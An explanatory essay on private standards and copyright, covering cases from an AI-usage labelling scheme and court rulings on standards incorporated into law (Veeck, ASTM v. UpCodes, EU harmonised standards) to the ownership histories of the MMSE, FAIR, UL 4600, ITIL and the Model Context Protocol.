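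AIUC Global's *Code of Practice* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. The company claims copyright in the Code and allows people to reproduce it only unaltered, for personal use or within their own organisation. It reserves the label names when they are combined with the scheme's name, as in "AI Usage Classifications – Human-Led". A badge on a social media image must cover at least a tenth of it, and a badge on a video must appear for at least three seconds at the start. AIUC Global can audit licensees and may publicise breaches in media releases or in comments under the offending posts. Licensees have no say in how the company or the classifications are run.

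AIUC Global's *Code of Practice* (2025) has a shorter version, possibly a draft, in which the company claims exclusive ownership of the label names and definitions themselves and the right to amend the Code at any time.

AIUC Global can enforce much of this against people who have accepted the licence. Against everyone else, it has to rely on its trademark and copyright. Someone who put its badge on a report without a licence would be in a weak legal position. But "AI-free" and "AI-generated" are ordinary descriptions, and Australian copyright, like American, doesn't protect the idea of sorting work into five levels of AI involvement. A university could write its own five definitions, design its own symbols and ask students to use them. A subscriber mainly pays for the official badges, the tool for choosing between them and a place on the public register.

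The legal status of the mark is unclear. In the full Code, the company calls itself the registered owner of certification trade mark 2570674, but describes the rules as still "being considered" by Australia's competition regulator, the ACCC. According to IP Australia's *Certification trade marks*, the ACCC must approve the rules before a certification mark can be registered, so the two statements can't both be true of the same mark at the same time. The number may belong to an ordinary trade mark, or AIUC Global may not have updated the Code after getting approval. A prospective subscriber can look the number up in IP Australia's public register.

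The answer matters because a certification mark would put its owner under outside supervision. The ACCC checks whether the assessors have the necessary skills and whether the rules harm competition or mislead consumers. The owner also needs the ACCC's approval to change the rules or transfer the mark, so AIUC Global couldn't amend the Code on its own.

The ACCC might well ask who does the assessing. Under the Code, users choose their own label with the help of a decision tree. AIUC Global says it won't certify the accuracy of their declarations and may rely on them without checking. It may order an independent audit, in which case it appoints and pays the auditor itself, which is better than letting the licensee do so. But a reader who sees an "AI-Free" badge is normally relying on the user's own declaration.

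The company can also end the licence of anyone who challenges its rights in the mark. American courts have been wary of contracts that discourage such challenges. In 2003 a federal appeals court in New York refused to hold a former licensee of the Idaho Potato Commission to its promise not to contest the commission's certification marks, because the public has an interest in whether such marks are valid. That ruling doesn't bind Australian courts, and AIUC Global threatens to end the licence instead of forbidding the challenge. The effect could still be similar, since a subscriber with the badge on hundreds of documents would have a strong reason not to challenge the mark.

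## What happens to copyright when a law adopts the standard?

Suppose Illinois required every company that sells hiring software to score at least 70 on Halyard, the Chicago consultant's scorecard. Those companies would have to buy her text to find out what the law required. She would still be its author, but people also have a strong claim to read and copy the laws that bind them. Courts in the United States and Europe have weighed these claims against each other, so far in cases about buildings, toys and cigarettes.

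Lawmakers usually adopt a standard by naming it in a statute rather than copying its text, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. A city can also do this indirectly by adopting a model building code that names other standards. Restrepo (2026) points out in *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* that the practice saves governments work, but a builder may face penalties for breaking a rule that the public code doesn't contain. Federal regulations alone refer to private standards more than 23,000 times, according to Pauley (2026) in *Statement of Jim Pauley*. These standards must be "reasonably available" to the people they affect, but selling them at a reasonable price is enough.

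Under the EU's presumption of conformity, a company that doesn't follow a harmonised standard may, at least on paper, prove in some other way that it meets the law. *Is it really all about the money?* (Kanevskaia, 2024) explains why few companies try. Other proof is difficult and expensive, whereas anyone who challenges a company that followed the standard has to show that the product doesn't meet it or that the standard itself is inadequate. Yet the EU's Official Journal prints only a reference to the standard, not its text.

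### A building code in two Texas towns

In 1997 Peter Veeck, who ran a non-commercial website about north Texas, decided to post the building codes of Anna and Savoy, two towns that had adopted a model code by the non-profit Southern Building Code Congress International (SBCCI). He couldn't easily find the towns' own copies, so he bought the code on disk from SBCCI for $72 and posted it, although the licence forbade this.

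SBCCI won at first, but in 2002 the full Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, ruled for Veeck. Jones (2002), in *Veeck v. Southern Building Code Congress International, Inc*, gave two reasons. The first was that nobody can own the law, whoever drafted it, because it takes its authority from the public. The second was merger, because Anna's building code can be stated accurately in only one way, so its wording had become a fact. SBCCI kept its copyright in the model code, and Veeck would have lost if he had published it as a model code rather than as Anna's law.

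In his dissent, Judge Patrick Higginbotham called the merger argument circular. He reasoned that SBCCI could have written its code in many ways, and that the law could be stated in only one way because the towns had adopted SBCCI's wording. He added that the towns could have paid engineers to write a code, but their elected representatives chose to use a copyrighted one.

Jones also limited the ruling to codes that their authors write and promote for use as legislation. A work doesn't become law just because a statute refers to it. One of her examples was the guide to used-car prices that the New York appeals court had protected in 1994. State law listed it among several standards for valuing a wrecked car, but its publisher hadn't written it for that purpose or asked the state to adopt it.

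Most technical standards fall somewhere between SBCCI's code and the price guide. Engineers use them whether or not a law requires it, but laws often require it. ASTM International, a non-profit that writes industrial standards, and two other standards bodies sued Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit that posts legal materials online. In 2023, the appeals court in Washington held that posting 184 standards that laws had incorporated was fair use, a defence that permits some copying of copyrighted works. The court therefore didn't need to decide whether the standards had lost their copyright.

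### UpCodes and the ten ASTM standards

UpCodes, a start-up founded in 2016, does something similar for profit. Anyone with an account can read its library of building codes for free, and subscribers pay for extras such as annotation and AI tools. In April 2024 it began posting ASTM standards without a licence, including ten on steel and aluminium in construction. The International Building Code references all ten, and Philadelphia has adopted that code as law.

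ASTM sued and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to take the standards down while the case continued. The trial judge refused, and on April 7, 2026, the Third Circuit, the appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld the refusal. Restrepo, writing for the three judges, went through the four factors that the Copyright Act lists for fair use:

- **Purpose of the copying.** This favoured UpCodes. ASTM publishes current best practice, while UpCodes publishes the law in force, including old versions of nine standards that ASTM had since updated. The court found this purpose different enough to be "transformative", even though UpCodes hadn't changed a word. Its commercial interest made little difference, because customers pay for the tools and not for the text.
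- **Nature of the work.** This strongly favoured UpCodes, because copyright protects factual works less than creative ones, and adoption into law had moved the standards further from its core.
- **Amount copied.** UpCodes had copied everything, which normally counts against fair use, but the building code hadn't limited its references to particular passages. Even optional material can matter. One standard lets the wall of a steel pipe pile be up to 12.5% thinner than specified, and a table in its non-mandatory appendix gives the resulting minimum thicknesses.
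- **Effect on the market.** This favoured neither side. Free copies could replace purchases, but ASTM hadn't shown how many subscribers had cancelled or how much it earned from standards that laws had adopted. The court also weighed the benefit of public access against the risk that ASTM would produce fewer or worse standards.

The judges decided only that UpCodes would probably win, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc'y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026) classifies the result as a preliminary finding. Better evidence about ASTM's sales could still change that result.

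The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argues in *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol's Transformative Use Clarifications* that the court mistook UpCodes' mission statement for its actual purpose. It says that under the court's reasoning, any company could copy standards for free and profit from its visitors, as long as it described its mission as public access. The group also objects that UpCodes offers the same complete text to the same engineers as ASTM does.

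The complaint about the mission statement is overstated. Restrepo quoted it but also relied on what UpCodes does. UpCodes leaves out standards that no law has adopted, and it keeps superseded versions online because they are still the law. A company that mainly wanted to undercut ASTM would post the newest editions. The objection about the market is stronger. ASTM sells a subscription to more than 2,300 standards that building codes name, and the court admitted knowing too little about this product. Since UpCodes has the burden of proving fair use, the missing evidence might reasonably have counted against it.

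The case was due to continue in the trial court, where both sides can collect that evidence. The ruling may also affect a dispute about training AI. The Third Circuit's April 27 order in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH, et al v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026) gave the parties 14 days to explain what UpCodes means for their appeal. Ross had used editorial summaries from Thomson Reuters' legal database, Westlaw, to train a competing research tool, and argues that this use was also transformative.

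### The Pro Codes Act

Congress could settle part of this. The Pro Codes Act would let a standard keep its copyright after a law named it, if the public could read the standard online for free, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Cornyn, colleagues introduce Pro Codes Act* (2026). Congress.wiki's *Pro Codes Act* (2023) records that the House voted 248 to 127 for an earlier version in July 2024, two votes short of the two-thirds it needed under a fast-track procedure. Supporters introduced a new House bill in June 2025 and a Senate bill in March 2026. The Senate bill was still in committee in September, according to PolicySoup's *Pro Codes Act of 2026* (2026).

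Standards bodies disagree about the bill. Pauley, who heads the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), supported it at a House hearing on April 21, 2026. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers opposed it, and its lawyer explained why in *Written Testimony of John Delli Venneri* (2026). He said the bill suits organisations that write codes for governments to enact, but his society writes mainly for industry. If any town council cited one of its standards, the society would have to publish the text for free or lose the copyright. He also argued that the bill may violate the constitutional rule against taking private property without payment, because it offers no compensation.

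Research libraries oppose the bill because they want more access. The Association of Research Libraries' *Libraries Oppose the Protecting and Enhancing Public Access to Codes* (2026) says the bill would undo the principle that nobody can own the law. UpCodes' copying could remain legal under the bill, because fair use applies to works under copyright. But UpCodes would find it harder to argue that the public needed its copies if ASTM had to offer free ones.

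### Europe requires access but leaves copyright alone

In 2018 Public.Resource.Org and an Irish group, Right to Know, asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards that it had cited under EU rules on toys and chemicals. The Commission refused, to protect the commercial interests of CEN, which had written them. A lower EU court upheld the refusal, but on March 5, 2024, the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had to release the standards. According to Kanevskaia, the Court reasoned that the standards' legal effects make them part of EU law, and that the rule of law requires people to have free access to that law.

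The Court's adviser on the case had wanted to abolish copyright in harmonised standards, but the judges didn't take up that question or say who should provide the texts, or how. Euronews (2024) reported that the applicants' lawyers predicted a "full reset" of the European system. CEN and CENELEC stressed that their copyright was intact. National standards bodies have since set up online platforms for access.

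The Court went further on April 21, 2026, in a case brought by a Dutch foundation that opposes youth smoking. An EU directive limits harmful emissions from cigarettes but relies on ISO standards for how to measure them. IBF Solutions' *New ruling in the case of 'Free access to harmonised standards'* reports that people must have free, effective and non-discriminatory access to those standards so that they can check whether cigarettes comply. Because the EU chose to rely on ISO's methods, it must also bear the costs. Clarke-Williams (2026) suggests in *ISO standards that underpin EU law must be free to access* that ISO may have to open many other standards.

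CEN and CENELEC welcomed the ruling and noted that the judges had again left open whether harmonised standards are under copyright. They conclude that their copyright remains protected and that their current access arrangements are lawful. The Court did leave the question open, but that doesn't confirm that the copyright exists. The uncertainty affects anyone who wants to do more than read a standard. A start-up could study a harmonised standard on a read-only platform and still risk a lawsuit if it translated the text or built it into compliance software.

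ISO and the IEC are challenging the Commission's September 2024 decision to release their standards on request. The EU General Court's *International Electrotechnical Commission and ISO v Commission* (2025) sets out their arguments in case T-631/24. They argue that the 2024 ruling covered only harmonised standards, that the Commission is depriving them of property without fair compensation, and that it would release the texts to people anywhere in the world, including people not bound by EU law. The case still appears to be pending. The cigarette ruling weakens the first argument wherever EU law itself names an ISO standard, but it supports their argument about compensation.

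### Would free access ruin the standards bodies?

ASTM earns about 70% of its revenue from selling standards, which sounds like a strong reason to worry. But only some of those standards appear in laws, and free copies wouldn't replace every sale. If *s* is the share of revenue that comes from sales, *i* is the share of those sales that comes from standards that laws have adopted, and *d* is the share of these that free copies displace, the loss is

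*s* × *i* × *d*

With *s* at 0.7, *i* at 0.2 and *d* at 0.5, ASTM would lose 7% of its revenue. If *i* were 0.8, it would lose 28%, which could force it to cut back its work. Nobody has published the real values of *i* and *d*. PDF sales of the nine standards that ASTM had updated fell sharply afterward, which suggests that engineers don't pay much for the old versions that remain law.

Kanevskaia gives a much lower figure for Europe, where CEN gets only about 4.6% of its funding from harmonised standards. However, the national bodies sell the standards and set the prices, so they would bear most of any loss, and we can infer little about them from CEN's figure.

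Pauley argues that no other source of money would work, because government funding would burden taxpayers and industry funding would give the most interested companies too much influence. The NFPA does have to pay for technical staff and hundreds of meetings a year. But it already lets anyone read, for free, the standards that laws name, and it pays its bills by selling professional copies for under $170 each, which shows that a standards body can survive when people can read its standards for free. Its main complaint is about companies that copy and repackage the text, and there is still no evidence of how much money it loses to them.

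Standards bodies can be funded without charging people to read their standards. ETSI, the European body for telecommunications standards, publishes its standards for free and relies on high membership fees, which may keep out charities and consumer groups. France and the Netherlands have paid for access to some national standards that their laws cite. Jones thought that SBCCI could sell commentary and advice, and pointed out that builders and engineers want uniform codes for their own reasons.

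The funding argument matters less for many AI schemes, because they don't rely on selling their text. AIUC, the Cloud Security Alliance and the AICPA let people read their criteria for free. ISO and the national bodies that sell AI standards stand to lose more sales revenue.

### When an AI law names a private standard

In the EU, the 2024 ruling should cover EN 18286, the quality management standard that the Commission has cited under the AI Act. A small developer can therefore demand free access to it. ISO/IEC 42001 has no such status under the Act, so ISO can keep selling it unless an EU law starts to rely on it.

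The cigarette case could matter even more for AI testing, because it was about methods of measurement. Suppose an EU law set a maximum rate of harmful answers for chatbots and named a private benchmark to measure it. By the same reasoning, people would need free access to the method. The benchmark's owner would want to keep its prompts secret, and might argue that publishing the criteria, the scoring rule and some sample prompts was enough. None of these cases involved secret test items, so a legislator would be wise to decide whether the full set of prompts can stay secret before naming the benchmark.

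In the United States, much depends on what exactly the law does with the text. For Halyard, the cases suggest something like this:

| What a state law does with Halyard | May a rival post the text without permission? |
|---|---|
| Enacts the scorecard as the state's own rules | Yes under the Fifth Circuit's approach, if the consultant wrote and promoted it for that use; probably fair use otherwise |
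| Requires companies to meet the whole 2027 edition | Probably, but only that edition |
| Requires companies to meet the eight questions on data | Probably those eight, with whatever explains them |
| Names Halyard as one of several ways to comply | Doubtful, because the law doesn't make anyone follow it |

None of the three American rulings binds a court in Illinois. The last row matters most for AI, because legislators who don't want to impose one framework may list several. Colorado's AI law, as first passed in 2024, named ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework as standards for judging a company's risk management. A publisher who posted all of ISO/IEC 42001 because of such a mention would take a considerable risk. Restrepo warned that UpCodes couldn't necessarily copy a whole standard that a code merely mentions, because how much of it becomes law depends on the scope of the reference.

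European judges have given less weight to the fact that a standard is optional. Harmonised standards are also optional, but the Court ordered access to them because companies in practice have little choice about using them. If an EU law gave a proprietary scheme the same presumption of conformity, its owner should expect similar demands for access.

Losing control of the text would cost such an owner less than it would cost ASTM. Anyone can already read the AIUC-1 requirements, but only AIUC can issue certificates and approve auditors. If a state protected certified companies from some lawsuits, the law would increase demand for both certificates and auditor approvals. A legislature that wanted competition would have to accept equivalent certificates, or make AIUC license other certifiers as a condition of being named in the law.

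A legislature that adopts the standard would also have to choose an edition. AIUC revises its requirements every quarter, so a statute that named the July 2026 version would soon be out of date, like the building codes that still rely on old ASTM standards. Naming "the latest version" would avoid this, but it would let AIUC change what the law requires without a legislative vote, and some state courts have refused to let legislatures hand over their power this way.

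## What became of standards that one person or a small team built first?

A legislature that names a private standard also takes a risk on who will own it later. The people who write a standard can sell it, give it away, or begin to enforce rights they have ignored for decades. Five standards that each began with one person or a small team have had very different histories. Two concern AI, and the others are a memory test, a method for estimating security risks, and a set of manuals for IT departments.

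### The Mini-Mental State Examination

In 1975 the American psychiatrists Marshal Folstein, Susan Folstein and Paul McHugh published a short test for signs of dementia. The patient gives the date, remembers three objects, does some arithmetic and copies a drawing, in about ten minutes. Medical students memorised the test, and textbooks, pocket guides and websites reprinted it. It became the usual way to screen for cognitive problems, and for decades nobody charged people to use it.

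The test was under copyright the whole time. *Copyright and Open Access at the Bedside*, by Newman, a physician, and Feldman, a law professor (New England Journal of Medicine, December 29, 2011), describes how the test's authors began to use their rights. In 2000 they transferred the copyright to MiniMental, a corporation that the Folsteins had founded. In 2001 MiniMental gave a test publisher, Psychological Assessment Resources (PAR), an exclusive worldwide licence to publish the test and manage the rights. Newman and Feldman give PAR's price as $1.23 per test. *How Copyright Is Like Cognitive Impairment*, posted the same day on the law blog The Laboratorium, gives it as $66 for 50 forms, or $1.32 each. At the second price, a clinic that tested a thousand patients a year would have paid about $1,300, which an American hospital could afford but many clinics in poorer countries would have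 found difficult to pay.

Many doctors ignored the licence or had never heard of it. They noticed it in March 2011, when a rival test called the Sweet 16 was taken off the internet at PAR's request. Tamara Fong of Harvard and several colleagues had developed the test, a set of 16 spoken questions, and American Medical News (2012) reports that they offered it to physicians with open access. Like the older test, it asked patients for the date and place and had them recall three objects, but it added an exercise in repeating digits. Its developers had shown that its scores correlated strongly with those of the older test. PAR didn't explain its request publicly, so it isn't clear which similarities it objected to.

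Because copyright doesn't cover methods, PAR's claim against a differently worded test may have been weak. Newman, quoted by his university (UCSF, 2011), said that clinical tools resemble one another because they draw on the same research. He and his co-author argued in a longer article, summarised in IPWatchdog's *Copyright at the Bedside* (2013), that authors who had kept silent for decades shouldn't be able to turn a test into a source of income. But Fong's team would have had to go to court to establish any of this, and few doctors or hospitals want to do that over a free questionnaire.

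Newman and Feldman proposed that developers of clinical tools publish them under a "copyleft" licence. Anyone may then copy, change and distribute the tool, as long as they release their changes on the same terms. The developer keeps the copyright and can sell a separate licence to a company that doesn't want to share its version.

The restrictions still surprise researchers. Malik, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Correction*, explain that they started a diabetes study in 2019 with an Urdu translation widely used in Pakistan and learned only later that they needed a licence. They paid PAR retroactively and had to state in their paper that the copies were unauthorised. Fink, Buchmann and colleagues (May 2026), in *Correction*, report a similar settlement over a German version taken from a Swiss memory clinic.

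Switching to a rival hasn't always helped. The Montreal Cognitive Assessment, the test's main competitor, was free for clinicians until its owner announced in 2019 that it wanted users to pay for training and renew their accreditation every two years. The article *Cultural modification of neuropsychiatric assessment* concludes that the terms of both tests have made them unfeasible for public health services in most low- and middle-income countries.

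Even so, the older test remains popular with researchers. The rapid review *Early cognitive screening for individuals on the dementia continuum* found it in 164 of 258 articles, compared with 93 for the Montreal test.

However, its share of research may have stopped growing. In *Benefits and harms of copyright restrictions and conditions*, Badgett, Xirasagar and Okut (2026) divided the number of papers each year that name the test in their title or abstract by the number that mention dementia. They calculated the same share for a burnout questionnaire with restrictive terms and for four free scales, using papers on each scale's own subject. In the most recent trends, the shares of the two restricted scales were falling and those of the four free scales were rising. Six of the eight differences between restricted and free scales were statistically significant.

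The evidence is much weaker for the memory test than for the burnout questionnaire. The memory test's share fell by an estimated 0.047 percentage points a year, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 0.138 to a rise of 0.045, so it may not have fallen at all. Only one of the free scales, from Saint Louis University, also screens for dementia, and its trend did not differ significantly from the memory test's. The memory test's trend did differ significantly from those of a depression questionnaire and a checklist for newborn babies, but neither could replace the memory test for a doctor who wanted to avoid PAR's fee.

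### FAIR

Jack Jones began working on Factor Analysis of Information Risk, or FAIR, in 2001, when he was head of information security at Nationwide, an American insurer. A colleague had asked him how many dollars of risk his budget would remove. In the FAIR Institute's *State of the FAIR Movement* (2024), Jones recalls that he looked up "risk" in a dictionary that afternoon, settled on "exposure to loss", and divided that into how often losses happen and how large they are. He kept breaking each part down into its causes.

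For example, if a company expects a leak of customer records once every five years and a typical leak costs $2 million, its risk averages $400,000 a year. Analysts use ranges instead of single figures, and much of their work is defining what to count. Jones points out that a security team may report thousands of phishing attacks a day when it should count campaigns, each made up of many emails. At Nationwide, even a rudimentary version of FAIR cut the number of issues his team classed as high risk by about 90%.

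Jones wanted others to use the method but hadn't thought of making it a formal standard. The Open Group, an industry consortium, became interested in 2007, according to its account on the FAIR Institute's website. Jones and his partner Alex Hutton joined the consortium and contributed their intellectual property as the basis for a standard. The Open Group's members worked on the text and published the first version, a set of definitions, in January 2009. In late 2013 they updated it, added a second standard on how to carry out an analysis, and started certifying analysts. The members still decide changes by consensus, so Jones no longer controls the official text.

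In 2011 Jones co-founded RiskLens, which sold software for FAIR analyses, and with its support he later launched the FAIR Institute, a non-profit that promotes the method. Companies could read the standard and build their own spreadsheet, or pay RiskLens to make the work easier. Competitors could sell software too, and many did. Jones has complained that some vendors of risk calculations "really don't have a clue but tell a good story", and an open standard doesn't prevent that.

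In July 2023 Safe Security, another seller of risk software, bought RiskLens for an undisclosed sum, according to SiliconANGLE's *Safe Security acquires RiskLens for enhanced risk management* (2023). The sale didn't include The Open Group's standards, but it gave the buyer close ties to the FAIR Institute. Nick Sanna, who had run RiskLens and was the institute's president, became president of Safe Security and kept his post at the institute. In his letter to members, *RiskLens, Technical Advisor to the FAIR Institute, Joins Forces with Safe Security* (2023), Sanna promised that the institute would remain a separate non-profit. He also announced that Safe Security would be its technical adviser and that Safe Security's chief executive would join its board.

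The method is still growing outside The Open Group. Jones has written a newer model of how security controls reduce risk, and Sanna's letter makes the institute responsible for keeping that model open. A company that wants to influence what FAIR analysts do next could therefore work through the institute without winning a vote among The Open Group's members.

FAIR's use has clearly grown, but it is hard to say by how much. According to the abstract of a talk Jones gave to INFORMS, an association for operations research, 40% of the Fortune 1000 had adopted FAIR by 2021. That figure comes from a promoter of FAIR, and the abstract doesn't specify how much of its work a company must do with FAIR to count as an adopter. The institute had nearly 15,000 members in 2023.

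### UL 4600

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, drafted most of the first version of UL 4600, a standard for self-driving vehicles, with colleagues at Edge Case Research, a company he had co-founded. Koopman wrote it for Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which published it in April 2020, and he never had the right to sell it.

UL 4600 requires the developer to write a "safety case", an argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its intended use. The standard includes long lists of prompts for checking whether the developer has considered particular hazards. A robotaxi company might have to explain how its car recognises a person in a wheelchair, what it does when a sensor gets dirty, and how the company would find out if either of these went wrong. The standard doesn't set a maximum crash rate or a required number of test miles. The company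 chooses its own measures but has to defend them to an assessor who is independent of the team that built the car.

A panel of volunteers votes on the standard's text. About thirty people had a vote on the first edition, including vehicle developers, suppliers, insurers, academics and government officials. Under the American rules for consensus standards, no one interest group may dominate the panel. Anyone can propose a change, which passes if a majority of the members vote and at least two-thirds of the votes for or against it are in favour. The panel must consider the objections of those who lose. Koopman has remained a member, with one vote. The panel approved a second edition in 2022 and a third in 2023, which covers self-driving trucks more fully.

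Anyone who registers on UL's website can read UL 4600 there for free, but has to pay for a copy to download or print. A small developer can therefore learn what the standard requires without paying, although reading several hundred pages on a screen is tiresome. Koopman has also published free lectures about the standard and, in 2022, a guidebook for people who have to apply it.

Since a reorganisation in 2022, a non-profit called UL Standards & Engagement has published the standards, and a separate company, UL Solutions, has sold testing and certification. When UL Solutions went public in April 2024, the non-profit sold the shares but kept control of the company. The non-profit, which issues UL 4600, therefore benefits financially when UL Solutions sells more safety services, though it can't change the requirements without the panel's vote.

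There is no public count of the developers that follow UL 4600. The US road-safety regulator discussed the standard in 2020, when asking for views on how to oversee automated driving, but didn't make it compulsory. A developer can also borrow the standard's approach without claiming to comply, and that use wouldn't appear in any register.

### ITIL

ITIL, originally the Information Technology Infrastructure Library, began in the late 1980s as a set of manuals from the British government's computer agency, the CCTA. The agency wanted government departments to run their computer services more consistently and get better value from them. The manuals distinguish an "incident", such as an email system that stops working and needs to be restored quickly, from a "problem", the underlying fault that may cause it to stop again. IT departments around the world still use that distinction.

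Civil servants and outside specialists wrote the books, and the Crown owned the copyright. Companies bought them and were free to follow the advice. Training firms taught courses, and two examination bodies, one Dutch and one British, tested the students. In 2001 the CCTA became part of another government office. In 2006 that office chose a private company, APM Group, to run the accreditation of training and exams.

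The government gave up sole control of ITIL in 2013, when it formed a joint venture called AXELOS with the outsourcing company Capita. Capita held 51% and the Cabinet Office 49%. AXELOS received ITIL and other government methods, including PRINCE2, a widely used project management method. Several examination companies had competed before 2018, but from then on AXELOS used only PeopleCert. In 2021 PeopleCert bought AXELOS for about £380 million. The government's share would have been about £186 million before debts and costs.

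PeopleCert owned ITIL's text, name and exams. It began to sell the exams with the official book, so candidates could no longer save money by borrowing a copy. From 2023 it also required people to renew their certificates every three years, either by passing another exam or by paying for membership and recording their professional development. Someone who had passed under the old rules could reasonably have expected the certificate to last for life.

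Companies can still use the method without paying, so the costs fall mostly on individuals whose employers ask for the certificate. ITIL's owners have put the number of certificate holders in the millions, but this includes people who passed long ago and is a poor measure of current use. Alternatives include an international standard for IT services, which ISO and the IEC have published since 2005, and FitSM, which came out of an EU-funded project and is free to read and adapt. Neither has displaced ITIL in job advertisements.

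### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a common way for AI applications to connect to other software. A developer who builds an MCP connection to a company's calendar can use it with several chatbots instead of writing one for each. MCP is a technical standard and isn't used to score or certify governance, but it is an example of a leading AI developer handing a standard to an outside body.

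David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers invented MCP at Anthropic, which released it as open-source software in November 2024. On December 9, 2025, Anthropic donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund within the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block co-founded the fund. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) states that MCP's system of governance "will remain unchanged".

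The gift mainly gave the Model Context Protocol (MCP) a neutral legal owner, LF Projects, a company that the Linux Foundation uses for this purpose and whose trademark rules now apply. MCP's governance page specifies a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the code and the specification. Contributors keep the copyright in what they add, so no single owner could later acquire all the rights and charge for new versions, as MiniMental and PAR did with the memory test.

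Ownership of the name is less clear. Anthropic registered "Model Context Protocol" as an American trademark on November 11, 2025, according to Trademarkdir's *MODEL CONTEXT PROTOCOL*, a copy of the official data. Trademarkdir's *MPC* records a change of ownership on March 18, 2026, for a related mark, apparently the protocol's logo, and lists LF Projects beside Anthropic. In Canada, the government register's entry, CIPO's *MODEL CONTEXT PROTOCOL* (2025), names Anthropic alone as the applicant, and an examiner sent the company a report in April 2026. The transfer may be taking longer in some countries. Until it is complete in a country, Anthropic has some legal say over who may use the name there.

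The project's own maintainers control the specification and make the other technical decisions, while the foundation's board decides on budgets, new members and new projects (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, pay for the highest level of membership, but this doesn't give any of them a vote on the protocol.

Changes go through a procedure that the project introduced in July 2025. Anyone can write a proposal, but a maintainer has to sponsor it. The "core maintainers" meet every two weeks to discuss proposals and vote. Two "lead maintainers" can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the core maintainers.

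Both lead maintainers of the Model Context Protocol, Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, work for Anthropic. The Model Context Protocol (2026) team announced Delimarsky's promotion in April and, in the same announcement, named Clare Liguori of Amazon Web Services a core maintainer. Nick Cooper of OpenAI is also a core maintainer. The project's founders decided that members would sit as individuals so that no one organisation could capture the protocol. Under this rule, Delimarsky could keep his position if he moved to Google. But as long as he and Soria Parra work for Anthropic, the company's employees can block any change that its competitors want.

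On December 5, four days before the donation, *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures* (Soria Parra, 2025) set out how the maintainers could change these rules. Only a lead maintainer can propose an amendment, and two-thirds of the core maintainers must approve it. That group now has eight members, including the two leads, so an amendment needs six votes. LF Projects, the new owner, must also agree. If one lead maintainer leaves, the other picks the successor. Soria Parra considered open elections but rejected them as slow and potentially disruptive.

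MCP was already widely used when Anthropic gave it to a foundation. By December 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported it, and developers were downloading its software kits more than 97 million times a month. Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, calls the version due in July 2026 the biggest update since the launch, and the maintainers now plan a new version every six months. It is too early to know whether the foundation's members would keep working together if Anthropic and its competitors seriously disagreed about the protocol.

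### How the five compare

| | First writer and first owner | Who decides changes now | What users pay for or may not do | What happened to its use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-Mental State Examination | Two Folsteins and McHugh wrote and owned it | The copyright owner, with PAR managing the rights | They pay for each form and need permission to copy or translate it | Still very common in research, with a flat or slightly falling share |
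| FAIR | Jack Jones, later with a partner | Members of The Open Group | The method is open; they pay for software, training and exams | Grew, but only promoters have counted |
| UL 4600 | Koopman and colleagues drafted it; UL owned it | A balanced panel, by vote | They read it free online and pay for a copy | No public count |
| ITIL | A British government agency; the Crown owned it | PeopleCert | They pay for books and exams, and certificates expire | Still a common request from employers |
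| Model Context Protocol | Two engineers at Anthropic; Anthropic owned it | Maintainers, subject to a veto by two people from Anthropic | They may use, change and sell it for free | Spread widely before the transfer and is still developing |

Five cases that people remember cannot establish cause. Standards that failed under a strict owner, or faded away in a foundation, are much less likely to be noticed. The cases also differ in ways that could explain their outcomes. MCP is more useful to each company when its competitors adopt it too, while a doctor can use a memory test that no other hospital has heard of.

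Both owners that tightened their terms, PAR and PeopleCert, did so after people had come to rely on the standards. Doctors had decades of scores to compare with new ones, and IT workers had certificates that employers recognised. Users complained, but most didn't leave, or at least not quickly. Threats to switch may therefore do little to restrain the owner of an established standard, even if Badgett and colleagues are right that restrictions reduce its use in the long run.

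The other three builders accepted outside rules fairly early. UL 4600 had them from the start, MCP moved to an outside organization after about a year, and FAIR did so after about eight. After giving up the text, Jones could still sell software, Koopman had a vote and a guidebook, and Anthropic's engineers kept a veto. The three gave up very different amounts of control over changes, which the phrase "donated to a foundation" would obscure. Koopman can be outvoted on UL 4600, but MCP's lead maintainers can block anything they oppose.

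## Should the first builder keep control?

People who argue about who should "own" a standard often mean different things by the word. A builder can keep or give up at least five things separately:

- Credit for having written it.
- Copyright in the text.
- The name and the mark, including the power to decide who may display a badge.
- Change control.
- Income, from the text, the badge or services around them.

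Koopman is credited with UL 4600 and has one vote on changes to it, but he never owned the text. PeopleCert wrote none of the original ITIL manuals, but it now owns them and controls changes to them.

### The case for the builder

Suppose the Chicago consultant spent two years writing her scorecard, Halyard, and turned down $300,000 of other work. Most new scorecards attract few users. If one in five succeeds, a success has to earn about $1.5 million for a builder to break even on average. Her labour and risk therefore support a claim to credit and a good income. They give her a weaker claim to control over changes to the scorecard, because writing the first edition doesn't entitle her to decide what goes into an eighth edition that other people mostly wrote.

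The first builder's work also supports a claim to the standard's name, as a dispute over Markdown illustrates. John Gruber released Markdown, a simple way to format plain text, in 2004. Ten years later, Jeff Atwood and several others published a stricter specification and called it Standard Markdown. InfoQ (2014) reports that Gruber found the name "infuriating" and asked for a new one and an apology. Atwood apologised in *Standard Markdown is now Common Markdown* and changed the name, but Gruber didn't want "Markdown" in it at all, so the project became CommonMark.

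The blog post *Markdown and CommonMark* (2014) quotes the software developer Dave Winer, who thought the name wasn't Atwood's to take but Gruber "can't and shouldn't stop anyone from building on what he did". This seems right, because if Atwood had kept the name, users would have held Gruber responsible for decisions he hadn't made. Nobody was misled about Gruber's part once the new specification had its own name.

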